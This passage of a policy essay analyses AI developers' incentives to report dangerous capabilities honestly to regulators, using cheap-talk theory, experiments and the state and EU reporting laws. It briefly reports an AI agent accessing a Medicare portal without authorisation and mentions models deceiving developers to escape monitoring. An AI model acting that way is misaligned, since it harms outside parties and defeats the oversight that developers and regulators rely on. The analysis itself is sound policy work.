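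Repetition alone did little. Over all 15 games, senders in fixed pairs honestly reported a bad investment about 32% of the time, compared with 21% when participants got a new partner every round. Wilson and Vespa's estimates are too imprecise to rule out that the difference was due to chance. By the last eight games, senders in fixed pairs were honest about bad investments only 26% of the time. Several variants of the game with fixed pairs produced different results over those eight games:

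| Version with fixed pairs | Honest reports of a bad investment | Full investment when it is good |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 26% | 28% |
| Receiver sees the sender's whole plan | 32% | 35% |
| Transfers allowed | 57% | 52% |
| Free chat allowed | 80% | 86% |

In the second version, the sender chose in advance what to say in each state, and the receiver saw the whole plan after the round. An honest sender could therefore show its intentions even when the investment was good. Kivinen and Kuzmics make a similar assumption about what can be observed of the sender. The change hardly affected behaviour, so an inability to tell who was honest was evidently not the participants' main problem.

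In *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, Wilson and Vespa attribute the poor results to players failing to agree on how to share the gains. In the basic game, most receivers who heard bad news invested nothing, so honest senders usually got no immediate reward. Honesty also brought them little benefit in later rounds. On the same scale from 0 to 1, senders who honestly reported a bad investment in the first round earned a discounted average of about 0.41 per round, and those who lied earned about 0.43, a difference well within the margin of error.

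Chat helped pairs agree on a reward. With chat, receivers invested partly after 73% of negative recommendations, compared with 39% in the basic game. Two coders read 180 conversations. When the coders agreed, 77% of conversations mentioned the arrangement with the information rent, and only 7% mentioned one in which the receiver would keep all the gains. Only 7% of the conversations about the information rent clearly mentioned a punishment for breaking the agreement.

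For an AI regulator, this suggests discussing with developers in advance how lenient it will be if they honestly report danger. The inference is limited because the participants knew the payoffs exactly, the receiver learned the true state after each round, and a partial investment was never a disaster. A developer and a regulator would have to agree on a reward while disagreeing about the danger itself, and they may not learn for years who was right.

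People may also misjudge honesty when reports are imperfect. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, an experiment on reporters who care about their reputation, many reports were truthful even when a lie would have paid better. The evaluators struggled to learn how the reporters behaved, and they treated accurate reports as honest. This mistake improved communication because it gave reporters less reason to lie. An agency that made the same mistake might also encourage honesty, but it would punish an honest developer whose tests had missed a danger.

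## Today's reporting rules and how far they are cheap talk

Pure cheap talk is costless, nonbinding and impossible to check, and few of the safety reports that governments now require from developers meet all three conditions. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that fine large developers for false statements about catastrophic risk, and the European Commission can demand access to a model and test it. But the states' fines are small compared with what an early release can be worth, and much of what developers report rests on tests that no state official has a clear right to see.

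A cost makes a report more credible only if the cost depends on whether the report is true. For example, New York and Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their laws, but that share doesn't depend on whether a developer is honest.

### What developers must report

California enacted its law, SB 53, in September 2025. It covers *frontier models*, which developers train with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, a large developer must:

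- publish a framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and comply with it;
- publish a report on each new model by the time it releases the model, with summaries of its risk assessments and their results;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses;
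- report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers submit the confidential internal-use summaries and incident reports through a portal that Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

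Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. An analysis by the California Legislature lists amendments that added the good-faith exception, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces a version that would have required annual independent audits from 2030, which the final law does not require.

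New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that it happened. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that is still investigating can wait longer. A developer in New York also needs the agreement of a new state office to depart from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can make further rules.

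Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows no amendments by the House, which approved the bill by 110 votes to 0. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor signed the bill in July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties delayed for a year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither California nor New York has a comparable audit requirement.

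The EU's AI Act sets the legal duties, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers one way to meet them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is optional because a company may show compliance by other means. Developers that sign must give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

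Under the Code, developers also report serious incidents in stages. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says the first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, followed by updates every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident and a final report within 60 days after that. If an incident takes 12 weeks to resolve, the final report may arrive almost five months after the incident began. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. The three states ask for much less: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and, on the standard form, whether it involved internal use. A false account of a root cause is easier to expose than a vague one, because later evidence can contradict it.

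| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2026 | 2027 | 2027, audits from 2028 | 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Report on a new model | By release, to the public | By release, to the public | By release, to the public | Before release, to the AI Office |
| First incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
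| Outsider with a right to see evidence | None | None | Auditor | European Commission |

Federal law could change the first three columns. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the rival bills that Hashim and colleagues compared in December 2026 differ on whether to set any binding federal standards.

### How much a lie costs

Suppose an honest report would delay a release and cost the developer $100 million. Even if California caught every lie, a $1 million fine would take away 1% of what the developer gains by lying. A developer that sent the same four false summaries to all three states in one year would risk at most $4 million in California and $10 million in each of the other two, or $24 million. Fines of this size should leave communication close to cheap talk under Kartik's result on small penalties, though applying that result to these laws is an inference.

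A fixed fine also works best against the smallest lies. In the running example with b = 0.2, a developer gains 0.4x − x² by understating the danger by x if the regulator believes it. If a loss of 1 in the model is worth $1 billion to the developer, its best lie, x = 0.2, gains it $40 million, or $39 million if it is certain to be fined $1 million. The fine would deter only understatements of less than about 0.0025, which are also the easiest to defend as reasonable under the good-faith exception.

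The three states forbid any developer of a frontier model from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but their penalty clauses for such statements apply only to large developers. A smaller developer, such as one with $400 million in revenue, could break the ban without facing a fine under these clauses.

The EU's fines are much larger. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Even if the Commission detected only one lie in five, the expected fine at the maximum rate would be €120 million, which is more than a €100 million gain from lying. Article 101 of the AI Act also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers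 to a formal request for information.

Besides being fined, a company that lies publicly about a catastrophic risk could lose customers, staff and the trust of every regulator it deals with. These losses might be far larger than $1 million, but, like the fines, they depend on someone discovering the lie.

### Who can find out

SB 53 does not give California's emergency office the right to inspect a developer's tests or run its own. The state's attorney general might obtain the developer's tests in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to sue.

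Employees could give a developer a reason not to lie, because they might report it. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. Suppose that each employee who knows about a lie has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is about 10% if five people know and 33% if 20 know. A developer can lower this chance by letting fewer people see the full results, but that may also make its safety work worse.

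The Illinois auditor will have better access, because the developer must show it all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the law. The auditor can therefore discover that a test took place even if the developer never mentioned it. The audit covers compliance with the section of the law on the framework, the model reports, the internal-use summaries and the ban on false statements. Incident reports come under a different section, so the auditor would reach them mainly through the framework's procedures for handling incidents.

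The auditor gives its full report to the developer, which sends the state a redacted copy. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-related information. To judge whether the audit was thorough, officials must rely partly on a document that the audited company has edited.

The law bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the findings. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the following year, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has some reason to be lenient.

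With annual audits, a lie in a quarterly summary could also go unnoticed for four reports. In the earlier calculation, a developer with b = 0.2 facing that delay stayed honest only if it gave the next quarter at least 0.75 of the weight of the current one, equivalent to about 0.32 over a year. Applying this result to annual audits is an inference, because the calculation assumed that every report covered a new model and that the regulator could restrict each one.

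The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, and require a developer to reduce risks. A developer that claimed its model had "limited offensive ability" would have to consider that officials could test the claim by running the attacks themselves.

It is less certain whether they will do so often. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The article also notes that the EU's plan to delay its rules for high-risk AI systems does not directly affect these powers.

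The table applies the three conditions to each duty. "Binding" here means that the law holds the developer to what it has written.

| Duty | Costless to lie? | Binding? | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State frameworks | Nearly | Yes, until the developer rewrites them | Partly; by an auditor in Illinois from 2028 |
| State reports on released models | Nearly | No | Partly, because outsiders can test the model |
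| Internal-use summaries, California and New York | Nearly | No | No, unless an employee speaks up |
| Internal-use summaries, Illinois from 2028 | Nearly | No | By the auditor, but not by the state |
| State incident reports | Nearly | No | Sometimes, if victims or the police have evidence |
| EU model reports | No | Partly, because the Commission can require safeguards | Yes, if the AI Office has the staff |
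| EU incident reports | No | No | Partly, through documents and later reports |

### A summary whose tests nobody else sees

The internal-use summary in California comes closest to cheap talk. Suppose a developer writes that it assessed its engineers' use of a new model and found a low risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. The official who reads this cannot try the model because the company has not released it. SB 53 gives the official no power to ask for the test logs, and its five-year record-keeping requirement covers only what the developer removed from documents it published.

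The developer can also influence whether there is anything to summarise. The duty applies to "any assessment" of internal-use risk, and the developer's framework determines which assessments it does and when. An official who hears nothing about a model may not know whether the results were bad or the developer never ran the test.

The official may even have no one to ask for a second opinion. The provision in SB 53 that allows the state to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government does not mention internal-use summaries. SB 53 also restricts access to staff with a specific need to know. New York's law explicitly lets its office send the summaries to other government bodies, which might have experts who can recognise an implausible result.

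Quarterly summaries give the state a series that it could examine for patterns, as the regulator does in Jain's model, but the series grows slowly. If three summaries in ten should contain serious bad news, an honest developer would still have a 24% chance of reporting none in a year. It would take three years for this chance to fall to about 1%, and longer if the summaries keep covering the same few models. Nobody knows how often serious bad news should appear, so the state would have little basis for judging whether a developer reports too little of it.

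A developer might still be honest because it risks little from the office that receives its summary. Unlike the regulator in the running example, California's emergency office cannot restrict a model under SB 53, and neither can the offices in New York and Illinois under their laws. Those laws let the state act against missing or false reports, but not stop a release because an honest report was alarming. The developer may fear what legislators or federal agencies would do if they heard the news, and how much this fear affects its wording is unknown.

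### What agencies tell developers

Developers get very little in return for their reports. None of the three state laws requires an agency to warn a developer about a threat, to explain how it will respond to bad news, or even to answer a report. California's emergency office must review incident reports and, from January 2027, summarise them every year for the legislature and the governor. It must anonymise the information and leave out anything that would compromise national security.

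That would exclude the intelligence in the opening example about a particular group stuck at one step. Annual reports start in 2028 in New York and in 2029 in Illinois. They may include other information relevant to the safety of frontier models, so they could describe threats in general terms, but both states have the same rule about national security. SB 53 does require one kind of reply, which is that a large developer must send monthly updates on its investigation to an employee who anonymously reports a danger. It doesn't require the state to send such updates to a developer that reports an incident.

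The states also leave the thresholds to developers. Each developer must decide, in its own framework, which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and how to test for them. The legal definition of 50 casualties or $1 billion does not specify which score on a biology test should concern a developer. An agency could help by saying how a score compares with those of other companies' models, but the laws do not require this.

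The EU offers more dialogue. The European Commission says its AI Office has held technical compliance dialogues with developers since 2025 to clarify questions and improve how they assess and reduce risks. The Commission prefers to assess compliance through these talks and planned to continue or intensify them after its new powers began. Developers can infer something from this about how it intends to respond to an early problem. But the preference does not bind the Commission, so stating it is close to cheap talk.

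*EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March, before the enforcement powers applied, that an official had found some smaller companies forthcoming but larger ones hesitant to share information, including in a summary of training data that the law already required. Dialogue without penalties had therefore not been enough to get some of the largest developers to share information readily. This is the account of one official on one side of the talks, and the companies may have hesitated because of trade secrets or unclear instructions rather than bad results.

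In the United States, most of what national bodies tell developers is voluntary and general. Companies can compare their models with others using the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with the federal government's model-testing centre, and they can consult the federal list of practices for advice on handling incidents. Neither identifies an adversary or describes how the government would respond to a dangerous result. Hersman's proposed "fusion center" would provide some of this information.

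### Two disclosures by OpenAI in 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, it declared that the model had reached that level. SB 53 did not require a public summary of the risk assessments until the model's release, and OpenAI made both statements before then.

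The first statement was much less informative than the second. A cautious developer could truthfully say "we cannot rule out a danger" about almost any powerful model it has not finished testing. The statement is informative only if the company would not have made it about a less capable model. In the running example, the first statement resembles a message that covers a wide interval of danger, which the developer later divides.

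Both statements went against OpenAI's interest in lenient treatment, which makes them more credible by the earlier argument about grave warnings. But OpenAI also speaks to customers and investors, and a model too powerful to release freely may impress them. If OpenAI gains enough from appearing to lead its rivals, it could be biased toward overstating cyber capabilities instead of understating them. An outsider could not tell from the statements alone which way the bias runs.

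The declaration of 1 September was also more than cheap talk, because it committed the company to act. A developer that puts a model at the highest level of its own policy must apply the safeguards the policy prescribes for that level. If the Preparedness Framework is also OpenAI's framework under SB 53, California can fine the company up to $1 million for not applying them. The wording "cannot rule out" would not necessarily have triggered the same duties, so a developer could use it to warn of a danger while delaying the commitment.

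In the other case, OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, had accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later, depending on when in August it found out.

California's 15-day deadline would have passed if OpenAI had known before 26 August, and the 72-hour deadline that applies in New York and Illinois from 2027 would have passed in any case. But the incident may not count as critical under any of these laws. They cover harm from a catastrophic risk, and they cover stolen or altered models and loss of control if someone dies or is injured. They also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Unauthorised access to a health portal, with no injury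 and no such deception, would not be covered.

The state laws would not have ensured that Australia heard about it either. They require developers to report incidents to the state's own authorities, which may forward the reports to other parts of government but have no duty to tell a foreign victim. In the EU, the deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, according to BCLP. If the portal had belonged to an EU country and the access had counted as such a breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 5 September at the latest.

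Before OpenAI's Medicare disclosure, the Australian government could not treat the company's silence as bad news unless it already suspected an incident. Once OpenAI had told the government where to look, officials could compare the company's account with the portal's own access records, if these were complete. The Medicare disclosure was therefore easier to check than the statements about Astra, which relied on tests inside the company.

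### Outside evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, could make such internal tests easier to check. They can see which tests the company runs, including those it would rather not mention, and can examine models before anyone outside gets access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to embedded evaluators in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

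As of September 2026, both pledges were public promises by company leaders, and the laws described above do not require a developer to admit such evaluators. How useful the evaluators would be to a regulator depends on terms that a promise can leave open, such as whether the company can dismiss them, which models they may test, and whether they may report to the government without the company's permission. If they report only to the company, the regulator still receives the company's own summary.

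SB 53 offers a way to make the pledges binding. It requires each large developer's framework to describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and allows fines for failing to follow the framework. A developer that wrote embedded evaluators and their right to contact the state into its framework would have a legal duty to provide both. It could later remove these commitments, but would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

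## Staged reporting of dangerous-capability evaluations against a single report

Under the state reporting laws, a developer may have to describe the same danger twice, once while only its own staff use the model and again at release. The earlier description gives officials more time, but it can also change what the developer is willing to admit.

Suppose a developer runs the same dangerous-capability evaluations on the same model under both reporting schedules. With a single report, it sends the results once, shortly before the regulator decides on the release. Staged reporting adds one interim report after the first evaluations, before the developer's staff start using the model widely, and the regulator may respond by restricting internal use.

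No published model or experiment appears to compare staged reporting with a single report for AI. The closest policy proposal is Pistillo and Stix's *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024). They would divide each dangerous capability into precursors, arrange these in zones leading up to a "red line", and have developers tell a government AI safety institute about a precursor as soon as internal tests reveal it. They do not model what a developer would choose to reveal, so the comparison has to rely on more general theory, and every application of that theory to AI is an inference.

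### Earlier decisions and changed incentives

Companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). With a single report at release, the regulator knows nothing about the model during that time. In the running example with b = 0.1, it would set a restriction of 0.5 on internal use and lose 0.083. If the developer sent the same report before internal use began, the regulator would lose only 0.031 on internal use, the same as on release. The gain of 0.052 comes entirely from timing, because the developer reveals no more than before.

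The developer will be equally candid at the earlier date only if it wants similar treatment at both stages. A developer that uses the model to speed up its own research may resist restrictions on internal use more strongly. Suppose the bias b is 0.5 for internal use and 0.1 for release, and both decisions matter equally. A single report that settles both decisions then has an effective bias of 0.3, the average of the two, and conveys nothing.

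If the developer and the regulator treat the interim report as babbling, the final report can still convey as much as a single report would. Pure cheap talk therefore always has an equilibrium in which staging does no harm. Staging becomes risky when the interim report has consequences that last until the final one, such as a fine for an incomplete answer or distrust of a developer that kept silent.

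### How staging can end disclosure

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has found a real danger. If it admits the danger in a single report, it will lose 4 through delay and extra safeguards. If it hides the danger, it will lose 5 on average, because there is a 25% chance that the truth comes out and the developer loses 20. The developer therefore admits the danger.

Staging lets it admit the danger earlier, but also makes a late admission more expensive:

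| Developer's plan | Single report | Staging, mild response | Staging, harsh response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit in the interim report | not possible | 3 | 5.5 |
| Admit only before release | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Hide throughout | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the regulator responds mildly, the developer reports early and loses less than it would under a single report, because the two sides have time to agree on a safeguard before the planned release. If the regulator responds harshly, the developer loses 5.5 by admitting early. It loses 6 by waiting until the final report, because the admission exposes its earlier silence and adds a penalty of 2 to the original 4. Hiding now brings the smallest loss, so the regulator doesn't get an admission that a single report would have produced.

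The general condition follows from the costs of the three plans. Let A be the cost of admitting the danger in a single report and H the expected cost of hiding it. An early admission adds a cost r from restrictions on internal use but saves s at release. A late admission adds an expected penalty f. The costs are then A + r − s for admitting early, A + f for admitting late, and H for hiding. The developer admits early if

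r − s ≤ min(f, H − A).

In the mild case, r = 1 and s = 2, so r − s is −1 and the condition holds. In the harsh case, r = 2.5 and s = 1, so r − s is 1.5, which is greater than H − A = 1. If the developer would have admitted the danger in a single report, staging removes that admission when both r − s and f are greater than H − A.

A regulator could prevent this by reducing r from 2.5 to 2, which would make an early admission no worse for the developer than hiding the danger. An amnesty that removed more than half of the penalty for late correction would also lead the developer to admit the danger before release, as it would have without staging.

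Raising the chance of detection from 25% to 27.5% would also be enough, because the expected loss from hiding would then be 5.5. If each informed employee has a 2% chance of exposing the lie, as assumed earlier, the chance of exposure is about 25% with 14 informed employees and about 28% with 16. An interim report that two more people had to help prepare could therefore be enough. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) concludes that protecting whistleblowers from retaliation could make them significantly more likely to report wrongdoing. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may clearly pose a risk without breaking any law.

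Amnesty has a drawback, because it makes waiting cheaper. Suppose developers' values of r − s are spread evenly between −1 and 3, while H − A is 1 for all of them. If the regulator doesn't know about a danger, the expected harm is 1 during internal use and 10 after release. With a single report, every developer admits the danger just before release, so the harm is 1 per dangerous model. Staging gives these results:

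| Expected penalty for late correction | Admit early | Admit before release | Hide throughout | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 75% | none | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 47.5% | 52.5% | none | 0.53 |
| 2 | 50% | none | 50% | 5.5 |

The best penalty is just below H − A, but the regulator cannot observe that number. A penalty that is too low loses some early admissions, but one that is too high does far more damage because it leads developers to hide their results. With a complete amnesty, staging loses no admissions in this example, because a developer can always wait and then do what it would have done with a single report. A real agency can waive a fine, but its staff may find it harder to disregard the company's earlier silence.

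### What a regulator can do with early news

Early news is valuable only if the regulator can use it. Kolt and colleagues list several possible responses, including consulting experts in national security or public health, asking the developer for more information and running further evaluations. These take time, and developers have sometimes published documents too late to prompt them. Pistillo and Stix note that OpenAI released GPT-4o on 14 May 2024 and published the document describing its risks on 8 August, 86 days later.

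With enough notice, an agency could also arrange for defenders to use a model before attackers can. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the release of AI systems that affect software vulnerabilities. In its simulations, public release leads to a race in which nobody gains lasting protection, while a temporary gap in capability improves welfare. The evidence is indirect, because a panel of language models estimated the capabilities that drive the results.

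However, a developer can act on its own early test results without telling anyone. If a safeguard takes eight weeks to build and the developer discovers the danger eight weeks before release, it can finish the safeguard on time by itself. An early report saves further delay only if the agency contributes something, for example by starting a three-week review sooner or by describing a threat that changes the design. The saving s may therefore be small when the agency has few experts and no threat intelligence. An early report may have no effect in California, New York and Illinois, whose offices cannot restrict a model under the reporting laws.

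Reporting also has drawbacks. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that describing internal security and monitoring could create security problems and damage a developer's reputation. It adds that developers may be reluctant to disclose test results that reveal weak safeguards. Pistillo and Stix propose protecting reports more strictly as a capability approaches a red line, and classifying them if necessary.

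A form that every developer must fill in doesn't affect the choice between honesty and lying, because the work is the same either way. Follow-up questions asked only after bad news do affect it, because they create extra work for a developer that admits a problem early. An agency should therefore ask some follow-up questions about reassuring reports as well.

### Whether the response will stay mild

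The case for staging also assumes that the regulator will respond proportionately to an early admission. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends "a significant buffer" between capabilities that a project must report and those that trigger a pause. The paper discusses a government-led project, but a buffer could also reassure a private developer that a first admission will not stop its work.

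The buffer works only if the developer believes the regulator will keep its promise of a mild response. Suppose the developer loses 3 if the regulator keeps that promise, as before, but 9 if the regulator breaks it and orders a halt. The developer still loses 5 if it hides the danger. It then reports early only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the regulator will keep its promise.

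The ratchet problem gives the regulator a reason to break such a promise. Legislators may also ask the regulator's leaders why they let a company keep using a model that the company had described as dangerous.

A legal safe harbour could help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes one that can give reduced penalties or immunity to companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. This limits the penalty for past conduct, but the agency could still restrict a model that remains dangerous, and a developer with a new product may lose more from that restriction than from the penalty.

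Another approach is to choose rules that the regulator will still want to apply later. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a firm that learns about a technology both by expanding its use and by waiting. The firm cannot undo an expansion, and it either cares less than society about harm or gains disproportionately from success. They find that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows privately, by capping how fast the firm can expand and adjusting the cap as the regulator learns more. Of the rules that do this for every way the firm might learn and every such preference, only the adjustable cap works without the regulator committing to it in advance.

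An example with invented numbers shows why the regulator would keep to the cap. Suppose a technology is safe with probability 0.6. Full deployment is worth 10 to society if it is safe and −20 if it isn't, so full deployment now is worth −2 on average. Deploying a tenth of it first reveals whether it is safe, and the firm can deploy the rest a period later if it is. With a discount factor of δ = 0.5, this slower path is worth 2.5 to society on average. A firm that bears only a quarter of the harm expects 4 from full deployment now and 3.1 from the slower path, so without a cap it would deploy everything immediately. The regulator has no reason to abandon the cap, because it would choose the slower path itself if it controlled the firm.

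The cap solves the commitment problem because it depends on what the regulator itself can learn rather than on the firm's private reports, so the firm gains nothing by slanting them. A related paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), notes that if the regulator prepares for the worst possible way the firm might learn, rules designed to draw out the firm's private information do not improve the result. A less pessimistic regulator might still benefit from reports. But a regulator that cannot make credible promises may do better to limit the pace of deployment and use reports as a supplement.

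### Noisy early tests

Early evaluations may miss dangerous models and flag safe ones. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the science of evaluating advanced systems as nascent and says that people often discover unexpected capabilities only after deployment. Suppose 50 models in 1,000 are dangerous, and an early test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. It will flag 40 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, so only about 30% of the flagged models are dangerous.

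Uncertainty makes developers less willing to report early. A developer with an alarm can wait for better tests, and if they show that the model is safe, it never has to admit anything. Let p be the chance that the alarm is right. Reporting it costs r for certain, since the restriction applies until later tests settle the matter, and A − s only if the danger is real. Waiting costs nothing if the model turns out to be safe. The condition for an early report therefore becomes

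r/p − s ≤ min(f, H − A).

With the costs from the mild case, r = 1, s = 2 and H − A = 1, so the developer reports early only if p is at least 1/3. It would report early a danger it was certain of, but not an alarm with a 30% chance of being right. If later tests confirmed that danger, the penalty of 2 for its earlier silence would give it a reason to keep hiding the danger.

The regulator can make it worthwhile for the developer to report uncertain alarms early by responding first with further tests. If the tests reduce the developer's payoff by 0.2 instead of 1, the left side of the condition falls to about −1.3, and the developer reports. A rule that requires raw test scores may also be easier to enforce than one that requires developers to report when they believe a model is dangerous, because an auditor can compare the scores with the logs.

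Officials would also have to avoid relying too heavily on a clean interim report. In the example, the chance that a model is dangerous falls from 5% to about 1.2% if the early test raises no alarm. But the test doesn't measure capabilities the developer adds later. Relaxing the final review after every clean interim report could be less safe than requiring a single report.

Fixed public dates make silence easier to interpret when a developer has evidence that others can check. *Reputation and Disclosure in Dynamic Networks* (2025) models sealed records with public review dates. Someone who keeps a record sealed at a review date reveals that its contents are not the kind they would have released. Without public dates, a delay could have many explanations.

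Suppose three models in ten are dangerous and their developers stay silent. If nine in ten developers of safe models have proof by a fixed date and show it, a model whose developer is still silent has an 81% chance of being dangerous. If there is no fixed date and only half of them have shown proof so far, the chance is 46%. This suggests that interim reports should have dates that the developer cannot move, although early dates leave more developers with an honest reason for having no result.

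### Whether the relationship will last

A developer may accept a loss on one model to gain leniency on the next. In the harsh case, the developer lost 5.5 by admitting early and 5 by hiding. If a record of early reporting would reduce its loss on the next model by 1, it reports early as long as it gives that model at least half the weight of the current one. If the next set of officials has only a 60% chance of honouring that record, the required weight rises from 0.5 to 0.83.

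Some developers will expect a single release to decide whether they survive, which gives them little reason to build a record. The last-discloser problem also returns if both sides know which report will be the last. Kolt and colleagues suggest a reward for reporting that doesn't depend on leniency. Only developers that contribute safety information would receive information from other developers about risks and ways to reduce them. This could make early reporting worthwhile even after a change of officials, but a developer might contribute trivial facts to gain access to valuable ones.

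### A limited trial before general release

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a two-stage policy that resembles staged reporting. In the model, the developer may be more optimistic than society about the harm its AI could do to others, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic the developer is. In the first period, the regulator either permits full release or allows only a trial with a certain number of users. After everyone sees the trial's results, the regulator either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

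Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 100 million potential users would gain 1 from an AI system in each of two equally important periods, and that the expected harm to others is 3 per user. Full release would lose 2 per user, but a trial could show that the expected harm is only 0.5 (with probability 3/4) or that it is 10.5 (with probability 1/4). If a trial with 10 million users is certain to show which, and a smaller trial's chance of doing so is proportional to the square root of its size, Guerreiro and colleagues' formula gives a trial of about 8.8 million users, which has a 94% chance of success. A developer that believed there was no harm would release the system to all 100 million users immediately.

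Taxes do not solve the problem. A tax on actual damage doesn't deter a developer that expects no harm. A tax could correct for optimism by charging optimistic developers more, but they would then pretend to be pessimistic. This is the opposite of the usual worry that developers understate the danger in safety reports. A limit on the number of users avoids both problems, because every developer in the model wants a trial at least as large as the regulator allows.

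The regulator in Guerreiro and colleagues' model cannot commit to later decisions. It doesn't need to, because after the trial it wants to approve exactly the products worth releasing. It also never has to reward a developer for an admission. In staged reporting, by contrast, the regulator needs the developer to volunteer bad news and may be tempted to punish the developer for doing so.

Both schemes have a limited first stage, a later decision that uses what the first stage revealed, and a developer with private information. They differ in where the new information comes from. Guerreiro and colleagues write that their central problem is "not how to extract hidden information from an informed developer". Their trial creates public information that neither side had before, and the developer's private beliefs are an honest opinion about the risk.

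If only the developer saw the results, and it wanted full release regardless of them, it would always report success. Society would then lose 2 for each of the trial's 8.8 million users and the regulator would learn nothing, so the regulator would do better to forbid the trial. The model therefore supports staged testing when the regulator can see the results directly, but offers little support for staged reports that it cannot check.

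Limited trials already happen without a legal requirement. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of the trials they have in mind. Their policy works only if the developer can reverse the first release. If the developer cannot withdraw the product, as is plausibly the case once it has published a model's weights, the regulator can only permit or forbid release from the start.

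The policy also takes the product as given. In an earlier version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), the developer also chooses how innovative to make its product, and more innovative products are riskier. Testing and approval then no longer guarantee the best outcome for society, because the developer may choose the wrong level of innovation. Similarly, neither reporting schedule would directly control which models developers train.

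### Evidence from pilots and polluters

Regulators in other industries have encouraged people and companies to report their own mistakes. Their experience is relevant to the costs in the inequality, but it does not show how interim reporting compares with a single report.

In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration then set up a confidential reporting programme, and in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports.

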